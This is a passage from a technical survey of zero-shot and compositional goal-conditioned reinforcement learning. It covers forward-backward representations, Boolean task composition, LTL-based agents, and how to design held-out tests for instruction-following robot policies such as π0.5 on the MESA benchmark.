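To get the value of an action, multiply the visits to each state by the reward there and add up. Since F does not depend on s⁺, it comes out of the sum, and what is left is the sum of r(s⁺)B(s⁺) over the states in the training data, each weighted by how common it is. If the agent uses that sum as its z, then

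Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

Training also makes π_z choose the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. Because the policy always takes the best action according to its own value function, that function solves the Bellman optimality equation, and π_z is optimal for the new reward if the networks are exact. In practice z has a limited number of entries, so the result is approximate. For a single goal state, z is proportional to B of that state. A user can also specify a task that no goal state expresses, such as staying in the northern rooms and keeping off certain cells.

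Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as performing optimally on any reward function supplied at test time, without further training or planning. The survey cites a 2023 comparison by Touati and colleagues in which forward-backward representations did better than successor-feature methods over a wider range of settings. The two methods are closely related, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same network design for the forward representation F and for successor features ψ that take the task as an input. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the forward-backward method to objectives that depend on the whole pattern of visited states, not just on a sum of rewards.

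Much of the recent work is about the data the agent learns from. This is usually a set of recordings without rewards, and F has to estimate the consequences of actions that the recordings don't contain. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies errors in these estimates as a weakness of the method. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) has the agent collect its own data and trains several copies of F. The agent explores where the copies disagree most, and it learns from fewer samples than with other exploration methods.

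Of the designs so far that act without planning, this one comes closest to a separable goal. The variable z specifies the whole task, so replacing it redirects the agent without changing any weights. However, F takes z as an input to predict where the agent will go if it pursues that goal, and the design doesn't force predictions for different goals to use the same information about where the doorways are.

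Success on new reward functions cannot show whether an agent's knowledge of the world is separate from its goals. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* defines its problem with a single set of transition probabilities, and only the reward differs between tasks. An agent could do perfectly on every task of that kind with knowledge of the world that is good only for policies it has already learned. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the world as well, in a way the agent can detect, and then test several goals whose routes the change affects. If bricks block a doorway, for example, an agent that receives only its position and z will fail, because neither input has changed and F returns the same numbers as before.

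## Combining goals with and, or, not and then

Another way to give an agent new tasks is to combine old ones with logic, so that a user can ask for "the northeast room or the southeast room" or "a northern room, but not the northwest one". Four goals give 15 different sets of acceptable destinations this way, and sixteen give 65,535. If an agent trains on two such tasks and then solves all the others at the first attempt, that may be evidence that it keeps its goals separate from its knowledge of the world, depending on how the combining works.

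### Rules for and, or and not

Nangue Tasse and colleagues worked out exact rules for combining goals in their Boolean Task Algebra, the source of the simplified four rooms. The rules rest on the strict assumptions that all tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, that every action has one certain outcome, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Tasks can differ only in the reward for ending at each goal, which takes one of two values, high for the task's desired goals and low for the rest. In the four rooms the values are 2 and −0.1.

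A task is then a set of wanted goals. If g1, g2, g3 and g4 are the centers of the northwest, northeast, southeast and southwest rooms, then "end in an eastern room" is the task M1 = {g2, g3} and "end in a northern room" is M2 = {g1, g2}. An agent that has learned both tasks should be able to do "M1 and M2", whose only wanted goal is g2.

Ordinary value functions are not enough for this. Suppose the agent starts at the southwest center. The nearest eastern goal, g3, and the nearest northern goal, g1, are each six moves away, so they determine the values the agent has learned. Neither value function contains information about g2, which is twelve moves away. If the agent scores each move by the smaller of its two ordinary values, all four directions get 1.2.

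An extended value function, Q̄(s, g, a), has a separate value for each goal g. It is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then pursuing g optimally, with a large penalty for ending at any other goal. The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by stopping early. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set it at or below (r_min − r_max) · D, where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards and D is the number of steps between the two states farthest apart. In the four rooms that is −2.1 × 20 = −42. With this penalty, the best way to pursue g always ends at g, even in a task where g is not a desired goal. The agent therefore learns a route to every goal and the reward the task gives there. To perform the task, it takes the action with the highest Q̄ over all goals.

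The rules for combining tasks are then short:

Q̄(M1 or M2) = max(Q̄(M1), Q̄(M2))
Q̄(M1 and M2) = min(Q̄(M1), Q̄(M2))
Q̄(not M1) = Q̄(universal) + Q̄(empty) − Q̄(M1)

Every goal is desired in the universal task, and none is in the empty task. The last rule reflects each value about the midpoint between its values in those two tasks, so desired goals become undesired and vice versa. The table gives the best value for each goal when the agent starts at the southwest center.

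| Goal | Universal | Empty | M1 (east) | M2 (north) | M1 or M2 | M1 and M2 | not M1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g1, northwest | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 |
| g2, northeast | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| g3, southeast | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| g4, southwest | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The largest number in the "M1 and M2" column is 0.8, so the agent walks the twelve moves to g2. Neither task alone would have made it do that from here. For "not M1", it stays where it is and collects 2.

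Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks in the four rooms, and it could then solve all 16 logical combinations of them, including the empty task. In general, K well-chosen base tasks give 2^(2^K) combinations. They also tested a simple video game with image input, in which the agent collects squares and circles of three colors. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, it could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, with no further training.

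### Only two value functions to learn

Every number in the last five columns of the table also appears in one of the first two. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that this holds in general under the algebra's assumptions, so an agent can build every optimal extended value function from two learned ones. For each goal, the agent copies the universal task's values if the goal is desired in the new task, and the empty task's values if it is not.

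Q̄ is the sum of the reward collected on the way to g and the reward for ending there. The way to g is the same in every task because the map is the same. So M1 and M2 have identical values for g2, which is desirable in both tasks, and for g4, which is desirable in neither. In the four rooms, the values for the universal and empty tasks differ by a constant 2.1, except after an action that ends the episode at the wrong goal.

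The agent can then combine goals with set operations, without arithmetic on value functions. "Or" is the union of two sets of goals, "and" is their intersection, and "not" is every goal outside a set. The agent looks up its stored way to reach each goal in the resulting set and pursues the most valuable one.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared this method with the original one, which learns extra base tasks, in grids with up to sixteen goals. Both became optimal with enough training, but copying values reached that point sooner. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per network but more in total, and its final performance was no better.

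The proof makes success on the 16 tasks weaker evidence. The tasks involve only four destinations, and the agent learned routes to all four while training on two tasks. The rest is set arithmetic, which a programmer can do outside the agent. The stored values for the four goals contain little more than the 416-entry lookup table with a number attached to each move, and they handle a closed doorway or a new goal no better. A neural network that computes Q̄ may well use some of the same knowledge of the walls for different goals, but its success on combined tasks does not show this.

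### When outcomes are uncertain

The set arithmetic fails if actions have random outcomes. Suppose a traveler can take a taxi to town A or town B for 0.5, or a bus that costs 0.125 and ends up in A or B with equal probability. Arriving in a wanted town is worth 1.

| Wanted | Taxi to A | Taxi to B | Bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

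A traveler who wants A takes the taxi to A, and one who wants B takes the taxi to B. A traveler who would be happy with either should take the bus, which is the best choice for neither town alone. The "or" rule misses this. It gives the bus the larger of its two separate values, 0.375, and so picks a taxi. Each of those values counts half of the bus trips as failures, but a trip that fails for A succeeds for B. (The algebra's penalty for ending at the wrong goal would make the bus look much worse.)

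Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's counterexample extends this to any number of goals. Their world has one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set of size n has a penalty of 0.5/n² and leads to a random member of that set. For any set of wanted goals, the best action is the one for exactly that set, because an action for a larger set may lead to an unwanted goal and one for a smaller set has a larger penalty with no gain. So with |G| goals, the 2^|G| − 1 non-empty sets all need different actions. No method that stores a modest number of value functions and takes the largest can be optimal in every world of this kind.

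A planner doesn't have this problem if its model includes the bus and the odds of each stop, because it can then work out the value of taking the bus for "A or B" as easily as for A. So an agent that takes the bus the first time someone asks for "A or B" gives better evidence of a reusable model than one that solves any number of combinations in a world without chance. The experimenter would still have to make sure the agent had never trained on "A or B" itself.

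The counterexample is a worst case, and random outcomes cause smaller losses in ordinary mazes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof made their agents slip, moving in one of the other three directions with probability p. They retrained the value functions for each p from 0 to 0.5, then combined them without further learning. At low p, both methods came close to the best possible return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had already found much the same in the four rooms. At p = 0.5, both methods fell well short. The "stay" action, which ends an episode, never slipped, so an agent could not end up in the wrong goal by accident as the bus passenger can. This probably helps explain why combining worked so well at low p.

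The original method got worse faster than the copying method as p rose. With sixteen goals and p = 0.5, the gap in average return was 0.20 for tasks with the fewest negations in their formulas and 2.34 for those with the most, though the groups at both ends were tiny. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that errors accumulate because the rule for "not" adds and subtracts three imperfect estimates, whereas "or" and "and" only select one. In the video game, where just one of the five test tasks involved a negation, the two methods did equally well. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from combining goals in a random world and how much came from imperfect learned values.

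### Goals in order

"Then" is harder than "or", because a single destination is no longer enough. Researchers usually write such tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "next", "until", "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). To fetch coffee, take it to the office and never break a decoration is

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

The basic terms, called propositions, are statements about the current state. The agents below all get an error-free detector that shows which propositions are true, so they have to learn how to get coffee, for example, but not how to recognize it.

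A reward machine represents such a formula as a diagram of stages. For the coffee task, the stages are "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee", "done" and "failed", with rules for moving between them and a reward for reaching "done". Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed these machines in *Reward Machines* so that a learner could use the structure of its reward function, which reinforcement learning usually treats as a black box. An agent that knows its current stage needs no other memory of what it has done.

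*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) combines reward machines with the Boolean algebra. The agent first learns one extended value function per proposition. Given a new formula, a program builds the reward machine and works out which event leads toward "done" from each stage and which events lead to "failed". The program then combines the learned functions so that the agent pursues the helpful event and avoids the harmful ones.

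The algebra only concerns where the agent ends, so avoiding something along the way requires adding a memory to the state. This memory records, for example, whether the agent has entered a blue region during this stage. "At a button, having crossed blue" and "at a button, not having crossed blue" are then different goals that can be distinguished using "and" and "not".

Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that the resulting agent always satisfies the formula, provided that actions are deterministic and the agent can bring about every event the machine may require from any state. Its route may not be the fastest, because it optimizes each stage separately. The team tested the agent on four errands in an office grid. The longest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while people were present, then patrol four rooms. The agent practiced its 11 basic skills for 100,000 steps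 and performed near-optimally on all four errands without training on any of them. Ordinary Q-learning, trained for 400,000 steps on the errands themselves, failed completely on the longest. In a game with images as input, the agent was near-optimal on average but sometimes failed on tasks with difficult constraints, because small errors in the learned skills added up.

### Looking past the next step

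Optimizing one stage at a time can fail even when nothing is random. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room has a blue square and a red square, and the other has a blue square and a green square. An agent told "blue, then green" may enter the wrong room if it considers only blue, and then it can never reach green. Over a mixture of "blue, then green" and "blue, then red" tasks, such an agent succeeds half the time. As with the bus, the best way to do one part of a task depends on the rest. Locking doors also violate the assumption behind the Skill Machines guarantee, because they make some events impossible.

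Vaezipoor and colleagues instead trained one network that takes the entire remaining formula as input. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to drop whatever the agent has achieved. "Eventually red and then eventually green" becomes "eventually green" once the agent stands on red. The network's encoder is a graph neural network, which follows the formula's tree of operators instead of processing the symbols in sequence.

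Their main test world is a 7 × 7 grid containing twelve letters, each in two places. The agent trained on ordered tasks with sequences up to five letters long, and on avoidance tasks up to three steps long in which some letters ended the episode in failure. There were over 5 × 10³⁹ possible ordered tasks, so almost every test formula was new even when it came from the training range. The researchers then tripled the length of the ordered sequences and doubled that of the avoidance tasks. The table shows the average reward, where 1 means the agent satisfied every formula and −1 means it violated every one. The "one step ahead" agent is told only which letters would advance the formula, break it or do neither.

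| Agent | Ordered, training range | Ordered, longer | Avoidance, training range | Avoidance, longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network, with progression | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, with progression | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Recurrent network, no progression | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| One step ahead | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The recurrent network that received an unchanged formula throughout each task failed almost all of the longer tasks. The one-step-ahead agent never receives the sequence, yet it scored 0.94 on sequences three times as long as those in training. Much of the ability to follow a longer list of goals therefore comes from the program that keeps the agent's place in the list. Comparing the two networks with progression also shows that an agent can fail on a long formula because it reads the formula badly, regardless of what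 it has learned about the grid.

Increasing the number of avoidance sequences that had to run in parallel, from two to three, was harder. There, no agent scored above 0.64.

### Choosing among whole plans

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) does more of the reasoning outside the network. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages like a reward machine that can also represent tasks without an end, such as visiting blue and green in turn forever. The program then lists every path through the diagram that satisfies the formula. Each path is a sequence of steps, and each step specifies what to reach and what to avoid. The trained network estimates how well the agent would do on each sequence from its current state, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest estimate until the stage changes.

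The agent trained only on random sequences of this kind, not on formulas. In the letter grid, the sequences were at most three steps long, with up to two acceptable letters and up to three forbidden ones at each step. The letters changed position every time, so the agent could not memorize routes as it could in the four rooms. Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that searches the automaton and then pursues one proposition at a time. All three trained for 15 million steps. On 16 complex formulas in three worlds, DeepLTL succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. The next table gives success rates on tasks longer than any in training, and on a task designed to penalize careless planning.

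| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Six letters in order, avoiding another at each step | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Green or yellow without touching blue, then magenta | 50.2% | 9.2% | 79.6% |

In the last task, a robot moves among colored zones, and the blue zone makes going to green dangerous. GCRL-LTL picks green without accounting for blue and then cannot get there safely. DeepLTL accounts for the forbidden blue zone when it compares the two plans, and heads for yellow.

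The 13% for LTL2Action is puzzling because the agent scored 0.98 on avoidance tasks of the same depth in its own paper. The two papers sampled their tasks differently and may have trained the agent for different lengths of time. A gap this large suggests that success on longer tasks depends on training details as well as design, so a single failure is weak evidence that a kind of agent can't generalize.

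Later work keeps the automaton and changes what the network receives from it. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) returns to pursuing one subgoal at a time, and also tests on formulas with longer sequences and more things to avoid than those used to test DeepLTL. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) replaces DeepLTL's lists of acceptable situations with compact logical formulas that the program reads off the automaton.

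All of these agents are designed with the program that tracks the formula separate from the network, so editing the formula redirects the agent without changing the network's weights. The system as a whole therefore has a separable goal, but the network still has to turn "reach this, avoid that" into movement, and its limits are most visible there. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula with 11 letters whose automaton had 656 stages, but only 82% of the time on the much shorter "avoid a, b, c, d and e until f, then reach g". In training, it had never had to avoid more than three letters at once. Jackermeier and Abate attribute the difficulty mainly to the crowded grid, which leaves few safe paths, rather than to the complexity of the formula.

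When Jackermeier and Abate raised the number of propositions (colored regions) in another world from 8 to 20, performance also generally fell, and it varied more between training runs. They attribute this to some runs never learning to reach one of the regions and then failing every formula that includes it. The formulas therefore test the same few skills in different orders, so even a thousand successes are far from independent.

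In the main experiments, every proposition used in testing had also appeared in training. Vaezipoor and colleagues tried new propositions in a preliminary test. They described each proposition to the network by its features instead of giving it an arbitrary label, and the agent could then handle some unseen objects. A rule or the automaton also fixed the meaning of "not" in advance, whereas an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language has to learn it.

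## Designing tests with held-out goals

The agents in the previous section solved new formulas made of familiar propositions, and an agent with successor features can handle a new reward in a familiar maze. These tasks are new in different ways, and different shortcuts can succeed on them. Researchers test for generalization by holding out some cases, which means keeping them out of training. For a goal-conditioned agent, they can hold out goals, environments, or only particular combinations of the two.

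### Rows, columns and cells

The goals and environments in a test form a grid, with a row for each goal and a column for each environment. In the four rooms, the rows could be the four room centers and the columns four layouts, each with a different doorway closed. The agent starts in the northwest room and can see which doorway is closed. Each of the 16 cells is a goal–world pair, which is one goal to pursue in one environment. The experimenter trains the agent on some cells and tests it on others.

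| Held out | What is new | Strategy that fails | Strategy that may still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single cells | The combination of a familiar goal and a familiar layout | Memorized pairs: one stored route per cell | Replaying the route from the most similar training cell |
| A whole row | The goal | Memorized goals: one stored routine per trained goal | Going wherever the scene suggests |
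| A whole column | The layout | Memorized scenes: recognizing a layout and repeating what worked there | One fixed routine per goal, if it suits the new layout |

The choice of cells matters as much as their number. Suppose the experimenter holds out the northeast goal in two layouts, one with the south doorway closed and one with the north doorway closed. In the two remaining layouts, the agent learns to reach this goal by walking east through the north doorway. If it replays that route, it still arrives by the shortest path when the south doorway is closed, but it hits a wall when the north doorway is closed. Both cells are new combinations of goal and layout, but only the one with the north doorway closed can show that the agent is replaying a route.

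*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) addresses the same problem in networks that carry out sequences of tasks. It runs two sequences on 1,000 inputs and treats them as equivalent if their final outputs match at least 1% of the time. Each group of equivalent sequences then goes entirely into either training or testing. *CrossEnv* (2026) tests language-model agents on combinations of familiar environments that never occurred together in training. It instead compares the wording of test and training instructions, which is a weaker guide because two instructions that differ only in "left" and "right" can need different movements.

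Holding out columns alone gives little evidence about goals. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), agents had to reach a goal in unfamiliar mazes, and the best method succeeded in 40% of trials in one hard maze and 18% in another. This is evidence of general navigation skill. But the agents always had the same kind of task, so the test could not show whether they would have changed their behavior for a different one.

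Holding out rows has a different weakness, because an agent can score above random without understanding the new request. The agent in *Unicorn* (2018) had to collect objects of a requested shape and color, and its designers held out four of the 16 object types. It scored far above random on these four, but partly because it moved around efficiently and picked up the requested objects along the way.

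*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, an early benchmark with carefully held-out combinations. It uses a small grid world and commands such as "walk to the small circle". Each test changed one thing. For example, training called circles of one size "the circle" or "the large circle", and the test called a circle of that size "the small circle", with a larger one nearby so that the word "small" mattered. A standard neural network produced exactly the right actions for 97.7% of commands when the test cases resembled the training ones, but for only 35% on this test. When the target lay to the southwest, a direction held out of training, it got none right. On held-out yellow squares it averaged 55% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so a single run could have suggested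 either near-complete success or near-complete failure.

### How new is a combination?

Almost every sentence or scene is new in some detail, so calling a combination "new" is vague. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that divides each example into atoms, the basic parts, and compounds, the ways those parts combine. If a network trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" contains familiar atoms in a new compound. A good test should use the same atoms as the training data, about equally often, but very different compounds.

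To compare two sets of examples, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ over k of p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 when the two sets have identical shares and 0 when they have no items in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C with α = 0.5, and compound divergence is 1 − C with α = 0.1.

For example, a robot might train equally often on "apple on the plate" and "lemon in the bowl", then be tested equally often on all four pairings of these fruits and containers. Each fruit and each container makes up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. Only the two trained pairings contribute to the compound coefficient, each by 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 ≈ 0.27, so compound divergence is about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. If the test contained only the two untrained pairings, compound divergence would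 be 1. Because α is only 0.1, compound divergence depends much more on whether a pairing occurred in training than on how often it occurred.

Keysers and colleagues applied this to 239,357 questions, each with a matching database query, and compared several ways of dividing them into training and test sets. When they held out entire query patterns, so that no test pattern had occurred in training, compound divergence was still only 0.008, because the new patterns consisted mostly of familiar pieces in familiar arrangements. By choosing the division deliberately, they raised compound divergence to about 0.7 while keeping atom divergence at 0.02. Three kinds of neural network became less accurate as compound divergence rose, and the measure predicted their accuracy well.

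That prediction may not hold generally. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that networks handled new sentence structures better after training on a wider variety of ways to build phrases, which they note contradicts the link between compound divergence and failure. Compound divergence is also measured only on inputs or only on outputs, so it does not show whether a new instruction in a given scene needs new actions. An experimenter still has to check for replay separately.

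Held-out tests also need to be fair. Moisio and colleagues discuss a strict criterion from Geiger and colleagues (2019), under which a test is fair only if training showed every operation with every kind of argument the test requires. This would rule out testing whether a network that has seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a sentence can interpret one as the subject. Moisio and colleagues consider the criterion too strict, which seems right, since people make that step easily. But some limit is necessary, because a robot that has never encountered the word "radish" can't be expected to fetch one, and its failure wouldn't be evidence about how it stores its goals.

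### When the scene gives the goal away

A test with entirely new scenes may still not measure whether the agent uses its goal. For example, if a scene contains only a cup and a shelf, a robot can put the cup on the shelf without reading the instruction.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, put a bound on this effect for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The bound uses conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), which measures in bits how uncertain X remains once Y is known. The information that the instruction provides about the action, beyond what the scene provides, is

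I(action; instruction | scene) = H(action | scene) − H(action | scene, instruction)

The same quantity is also the information that the action provides about the instruction:

I(action; instruction | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | scene, action)

Entropy cannot be negative, so dropping the last term can only make the right side larger. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, so that H(instruction | scene) is at most some small number ε, then

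I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene) ≤ ε

A policy that learns by imitation has a training loss of at least H(action | scene, instruction) if it uses the instruction and at least H(action | scene) if it ignores it. The difference between these bounds is the information above, so the best policy that ignores the instruction has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it.

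In the four rooms, if each layout always comes with the same goal, the layout determines the instruction. H(instruction | scene) is then 0 bits, and an agent can ignore the goal without doing worse. If all four goals are equally likely in every layout, H(instruction | scene) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The four goals need four different routes, so an agent that ignores its instruction loses the full 2 bits over a whole route and reaches the right room at most a quarter of the time.

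Between these cases, a scene may allow several goals, with one much more common than the others. If one instruction accompanies a scene 95% of the time and another 5%, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, and a policy that always performs the common task succeeds 95% of the time. Even with 2 bits of entropy, an agent doesn't need to use the instructions if they all call for the same actions. For example, four equally likely wordings of an instruction to put the same cup on the same shelf carry 2 bits, but an agent can ignore them and still succeed.

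Xu and colleagues argue that most robot data are close to the case of 0 bits. A recording contains many camera images but only one instruction, and if a drawer is visible, the instruction is usually to open or close it. Training therefore favors the simpler policy that ignores language. Likewise, a high test score in such scenes is no evidence that the robot pursued the stated goal.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

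One remedy is to build scenes where several tasks are possible and only the instruction determines which one is correct. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires at least two feasible goals in every scene, exactly one of which matches the instruction. It cites an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-CF, in which strong robot policies sometimes performed a task suggested by the scene instead of the one they were instructed to do.

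They also ran controls on π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In 100 fixed scenes with several objects, they changed only the instruction. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot arm reached an object and lifted it.

| Instruction | What counts | Reached | Lifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the original target | That object | 74 | 48 |
| Names another object in the scene | That other object | 72 | 53 |
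| Says only "object" | Any object | 100 | 66 |
| Empty | Any object | 100 | 64 |
| Names an object that is absent | Any object | 99 | 66 |

Swapping the target hardly changed the success rate, which is good evidence that the words determined which object the robot went for. The other three rows show that the robot reaches for something whatever the instruction. (Their lifting rates are not directly comparable with the first two, because those trials could end early after a successful lift.) With only one object on the table, this policy would usually grasp it with or without an instruction, so it would appear to follow instructions.

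If an agent does as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, it can infer the goal from the scene, and the test needs changing. Swapped instructions test whether the agent does what the instruction says. Impossible instructions test whether the agent acts only when it has a goal it can pursue.

Moving objects tests whether a policy has learned a different shortcut, such as taking "the bowl" to mean the left side of the table. Xu and colleagues used the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which swaps the positions of objects while keeping the instruction the same, and separately changes the instruction to name another object in the same scene. Replaying a training movement fails in both cases. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 94% of trials on the original benchmark and in none on either changed version.

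Success also depends on motor skill, so Zhao and colleagues scored reaching the right object separately from lifting it. With five other kinds of object on the table, the robot model GR00T N1.7 reached the named object in 76% of trials and lifted it in 17%. Its success rate alone would suggest that it usually failed to identify the named object. With instructions such as "pick the cup left of the bowl", the difficulty was choosing the right object, because a second object of the same kind lay elsewhere. The three best policies reached the right one 46% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing between the two at random.

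### MESA, a worked design

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) combines most of these ideas in a simulated benchmark. The single-arm version has 7,000 training demonstrations covering 70 tasks, such as "put the apple on the tray".

A program places the target object and its destination on the table and then adds others. Each added object is one that some training task puts into a destination already on the table, and each added destination is one that training used for an object already there. Every scene therefore allows several tasks that the robot has practiced. In one example, the task was to open a box, put an apple in it and close it. The table also held a bell pepper, a tray, a bottle of water, a pan, a tomato and a squash. The program listed 17 other outcomes as wrong tasks, such as the tomato in the box or the apple on the tray. (One of the 17, the pan on top of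 itself, is impossible.)

Each of the five test suites changes something different. One uses the trained tasks with new arrangements and new surrounding objects. The spatial suite puts target objects on the half of the table where they never appeared in training. The instance suite replaces objects with unfamiliar ones of the same kind. The composite suite combines practiced steps in new ways, and the goals in the category suite involve kinds of object that never appeared in the demonstrations, such as a beet. In the grid, the first three suites change the columns and the last two add rows.

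The benchmark records whether the robot completed the requested task, a wrong one, or none. The language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

where S is the rate of success and D the rate at which the robot completes a wrong task. The table gives the results for π0.5, the strongest policy, after further training on the demonstrations. Each percentage in the D column follows from the other two.

| Suite | Success (S) | Wrong task (D) | Language-following (L) |
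| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained tasks | 62.8 | about 9 | 87.6 |
| Spatial | 68.6 | about 13 | 84.5 |
| Instance | 55.4 | about 17 | 76.9 |
| Composite | 46.7 | about 11 | 81.5 |
| Category | 26.4 | about 33 | 44.1 |

With unfamiliar kinds of object, the robot completed a wrong task more often than the right one. It could still pick objects up and put them down, but it often chose the wrong one. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the instructions with random ones from the benchmark, success fell sharply, which confirms that the robot could not infer the tasks from the scenes alone.

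Averages over a suite can mislead. The spatial score is higher than the score on trained tasks only because the spatial suite uses ten relatively easy tasks. With the objects in familiar positions, π0.5 succeeded in 73% of trials on those ten, so moving the objects lowered its success rate somewhat. In the composite suite, π0.5 could recombine objects and destinations but mostly could not complete tasks longer than those it had practiced. It averaged 65% on 12 tasks with a familiar form, such as putting an apple on a plate after practicing apples on trays and cheese on plates. It averaged 33% on four tasks that required opening something, filling it and closing it again, and under 5% on four that required moving two objects, when training had only ever involved one.

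One of the 12 familiar tasks was designed to detect whether the robot was replaying a movement from training. Training included "put the cup in the right side of the dish drainer", and the test instruction specified the left side. Success fell from 62% to 34%, but the drop alone does not show that the robot replayed the old movement.

The language-following rate ignores every trial in which the robot completed nothing, though such trials may involve a misunderstood instruction, a clumsy grasp or both. A more skillful policy also has more chances to complete a wrong task. π0.5 confused objects more often than a much weaker policy did, but it made sensible mistakes, such as taking an apple for a tomato, while the weaker policy seemed to grab things at random. The rate therefore needs to be read together with the success rate.

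Wilcox and colleagues also had a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, control the robot in a two-arm version of the benchmark, without any training on the benchmark. At each step the model received the instruction, three camera images and the position of the arms, and output a command for where the arms and grippers should go next. Ordinary control software carried out the movement. The model took about 13 times as long as the simulated robot, so it could not have worked in real time.

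| Two-arm suite | π0.5 success | GPT-6.1-Sol success | π0.5 language-following | GPT-6.1-Sol language-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained tasks | 68.7 | 41.2 | 92.9 | 73.2 |
| Spatial | 70.5 | 41.8 | 89.1 | 69.7 |
| Instance | 48.1 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| Composite | 37.5 | 34.7 | 80.1 | 74.3 |
| Category | 18.6 | 52.4 | 28.7 | 79.5 |

The language model was worse at handling objects, especially at passing them between the arms, but it scored higher on unfamiliar categories than on trained tasks. This is probably in part because the mix of tasks was easier, since 10 of the 17 were simple pick-and-place, against 27 of the 57 trained tasks. Even so, it followed the instruction far more reliably than π0.5 did. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that current open VLAs could get much better at connecting words to objects. GR00T N1.6, whose vision-language part stayed fixed while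 the rest trained, also did better than π0.5 on this suite, with a language-following rate of 56%.

Whether a task is held out depends on everything the model learned from, including its pretraining, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Beets don't appear in the demonstrations, but they appear many times in the pretraining data of a model trained on a large part of the internet. For GPT-6.1-Sol, all 57 "trained" tasks were as new as the category tasks. Unusual combinations of objects in freshly generated scenes are safer tests than rare objects, because an experimenter can be more confident that the combinations are new.

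### What a test needs

A test can show that an agent pursues a goal it never trained on, though not how it stores that goal, if it includes:

- goal–world pairs that are absent from training, including pretraining, but consist of parts that are present in it;
- cases in which repeating the actions from the most similar training task fails;
- scenes that allow at least two different tasks, with none much likelier than the others;
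- controls that blank or swap the instruction, ask for something impossible, or move the objects;
- a record of which object the agent approached and which task it completed, beside its success rate;
- scores on matching trained tasks, to separate a lack of skill from a failure to follow the goal;
- several separately trained copies of the agent.

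## Instruction-following agents in simulated worlds

Simulated rooms and mazes suit tests with held-out instructions because the experimenter chooses every object and every word. The agents that researchers trained in them between 2017 and 2021 also had no pretraining on text or images, so any instruction left out of their training was certainly new to them.

### New pairings of familiar words

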